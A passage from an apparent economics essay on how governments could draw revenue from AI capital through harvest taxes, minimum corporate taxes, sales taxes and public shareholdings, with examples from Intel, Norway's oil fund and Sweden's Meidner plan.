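His question matters more than the exact rate. The harvesting formula gives the amount people should take if they have the power to take it, and the model assumes that they do.

### When another country takes no harvest

Suppose two countries start with equal amounts of AI capital and earn the same return on it. Each year, one harvests 4 percent of its capital, including that year's return, and the other harvests nothing. Whatever the return, the first country's capital shrinks by 4 percent a year relative to the second's, so it is half the size of the second's after 17 years and 13 percent of its size after 50.

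The people of the second country get nothing from that growth until someone pays them, so the harvesting country may well have made the better choice for its citizens. But a government might be afraid to keep harvesting if it expected its rival to turn capital into weapons or outbid it for energy and minerals.

Competition would be harsher still if AI capital could move between countries. Suppose one country has 95 units of AI capital and a small neighbour has 5, and both tax it at 4 percent a year. The neighbour collects 0.2 a year. If it cut its rate to 1 percent and attracted all the capital, it would collect 1.0, five times as much, while the larger country would collect nothing. If the larger country matched the lower rate, the two together would collect only a quarter of what they did before.

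Piketty proposed a global tax on capital partly to prevent this kind of undercutting. Governments have so far agreed only to a much more modest tax. In 2021 about 140 countries and territories settled on a minimum rate of 15 percent on the profits of multinationals with yearly revenue above 750 million euros. In January 2026 they largely exempted groups with American parent companies, which include most of the leading AI developers. Even a full 15 percent tax would take only 0.75 units from 100 units of capital that earned 5 percent, compared with 4.2 under the harvest.

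A tax on sales is harder to escape by moving, because the government collects it where the customer lives. It would still apply to a foreign AI firm that sold to people. But it would raise little from firms that traded mostly with one another, since governments usually exempt or refund tax on sales between businesses.

### Public stakes in AI firms

A government that owns shares in AI firms can raise money by selling some of them, without taxing the firms' investment or waiting for dividends. Suppose the government owns 20 percent of a firm worth 1,000 that grows by 10 percent a year and never pays anything out. If the government sells 3 percent of its holding each year, it gets 6 in the first year and more in each later one. The money comes from the buyers of the shares, so the firm grows as fast as a rival in a country that raises no money from AI capital.

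The American government already has a stake of this kind. In August 2025 it converted $8.9 billion of grants promised to the chipmaker Intel into a stake of about 10 percent in the company. Intel had stopped paying dividends the year before, but its share price rose, and by the end of 2025 the stake was worth roughly $16 billion. The government has very little control over Intel, because it took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters.

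Korinek and Lockwood favour such stakes as insurance. A public fund grows as wage taxes shrink if AI takes most of the income that workers now earn, and it still earns an ordinary return if AI disappoints. They also suggest that public stakes could slow the move to the second stage. Norway's oil fund works roughly like such a fund. It owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares, and its largest holdings include Nvidia and Microsoft. The government aims to spend about 3 percent of the fund a year.

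A harvest can take more of a firm's value than a large public stake would. If a firm's owners withdraw 3 percent of its capital a year and the government takes 4 percent, the government gets four sevenths of the money that leaves the firm, as if it owned 57 percent of the shares. If the owners withdraw nothing, the government gets all the money that leaves. A 20 percent public stake would leave private owners with much more, and with more reason to invest.

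The government still has to acquire the shares. If it pays the market price, it needs the money at the start and gains only from later growth. If it takes the shares without paying, investors may expect it to do so again.

In the 1970s the Swedish trade union economist Rudolf Meidner proposed that large companies issue new shares worth 20 percent of each year's profit to funds that represented workers. The companies would keep their cash, so they could still invest all their earnings. If a company's annual profit was 10 percent of its value, the new shares would equal about 2 percent of the existing ones each year, and the funds would own half the company after 35 years. Business owners marched against the plan in Stockholm in 1983. Parliament passed a much weaker version that year, and a later government abolished the funds in the early 1990s.

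Meidner's plan would give people a growing claim on AI firms, even if those firms never paid dividends. A government could also require an ownerless firm to create shares and hand them over, which would immediately give it owners. But the shares would be worth having only if courts could make the firm treat shareholders as owners, so Weinzierl's question about taxes applies to shares too.
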